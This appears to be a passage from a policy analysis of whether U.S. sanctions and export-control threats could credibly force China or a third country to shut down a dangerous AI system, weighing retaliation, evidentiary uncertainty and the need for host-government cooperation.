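The timing of retaliation might also make leaders bolder. China took four days to ban Nexperia's exports, and Honda's plant kept running for a little over three weeks after the ban. If a threat got the system suspended within 72 hours, both governments could withdraw their measures before factories ran out of parts. That reasoning applies to minerals but not to banks. Markets could panic the morning after Washington cut off a large Chinese bank, and lifting the sanctions a week later wouldn't undo all the damage.

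The sanctioning state might just as well hesitate, because the danger may be uncertain when it has to decide. Officials might have only a laboratory's warning, an intelligence report, or a few attacks that they can't firmly trace to the system. In 2018, Washington softened its sanctions on Rusal within 17 days as aluminium prices soared, even though the cost was measurable and the dispute was familiar. A president would find it harder to risk a financial crisis over a disaster that hadn't happened and that some advisers thought never would.

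The demand could also look opportunistic. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry complains that Washington stretches national security to justify this. An American order to switch off a leading Chinese AI system would look to Beijing like another attempt to hold China back. Allies might suspect the same, especially after BIS traded away the affiliates rule. Sharing the evidence behind the order would help, but it might reveal how American intelligence agencies obtained it.

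The United States would also need help from the government it was punishing. Only Chinese officials could let inspectors into the data centre, search other Chinese sites for copies of the system, and keep the operator from restarting it. Sanctions on China's largest banks would make that help less likely, so a president might decide against them even if he was certain the system was dangerous.

Washington's response would probably depend mainly on how visible the harm was. If the system were already causing deaths, Washington could take measures it has avoided over Iran, but it probably wouldn't do so over a forecast of harm. In either case, officials would be much more willing to sanction the provider than its banks. A sanctioned provider could therefore keep paying its bills through a large Chinese bank that Washington was unwilling to penalize.

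Washington's threats would be more believable in Case C, where the data centre's government has fewer ways to retaliate. BIS has already warned that countries tolerating evasion of the remote-access rule could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). BIS could make a similar threat to a country that refused to stop a dangerous system. Sanctions on the small hosting firm in Case B would do the United States almost no harm, so the firm would have no reason to think Washington was bluffing, but the firm would also have very little left to lose.
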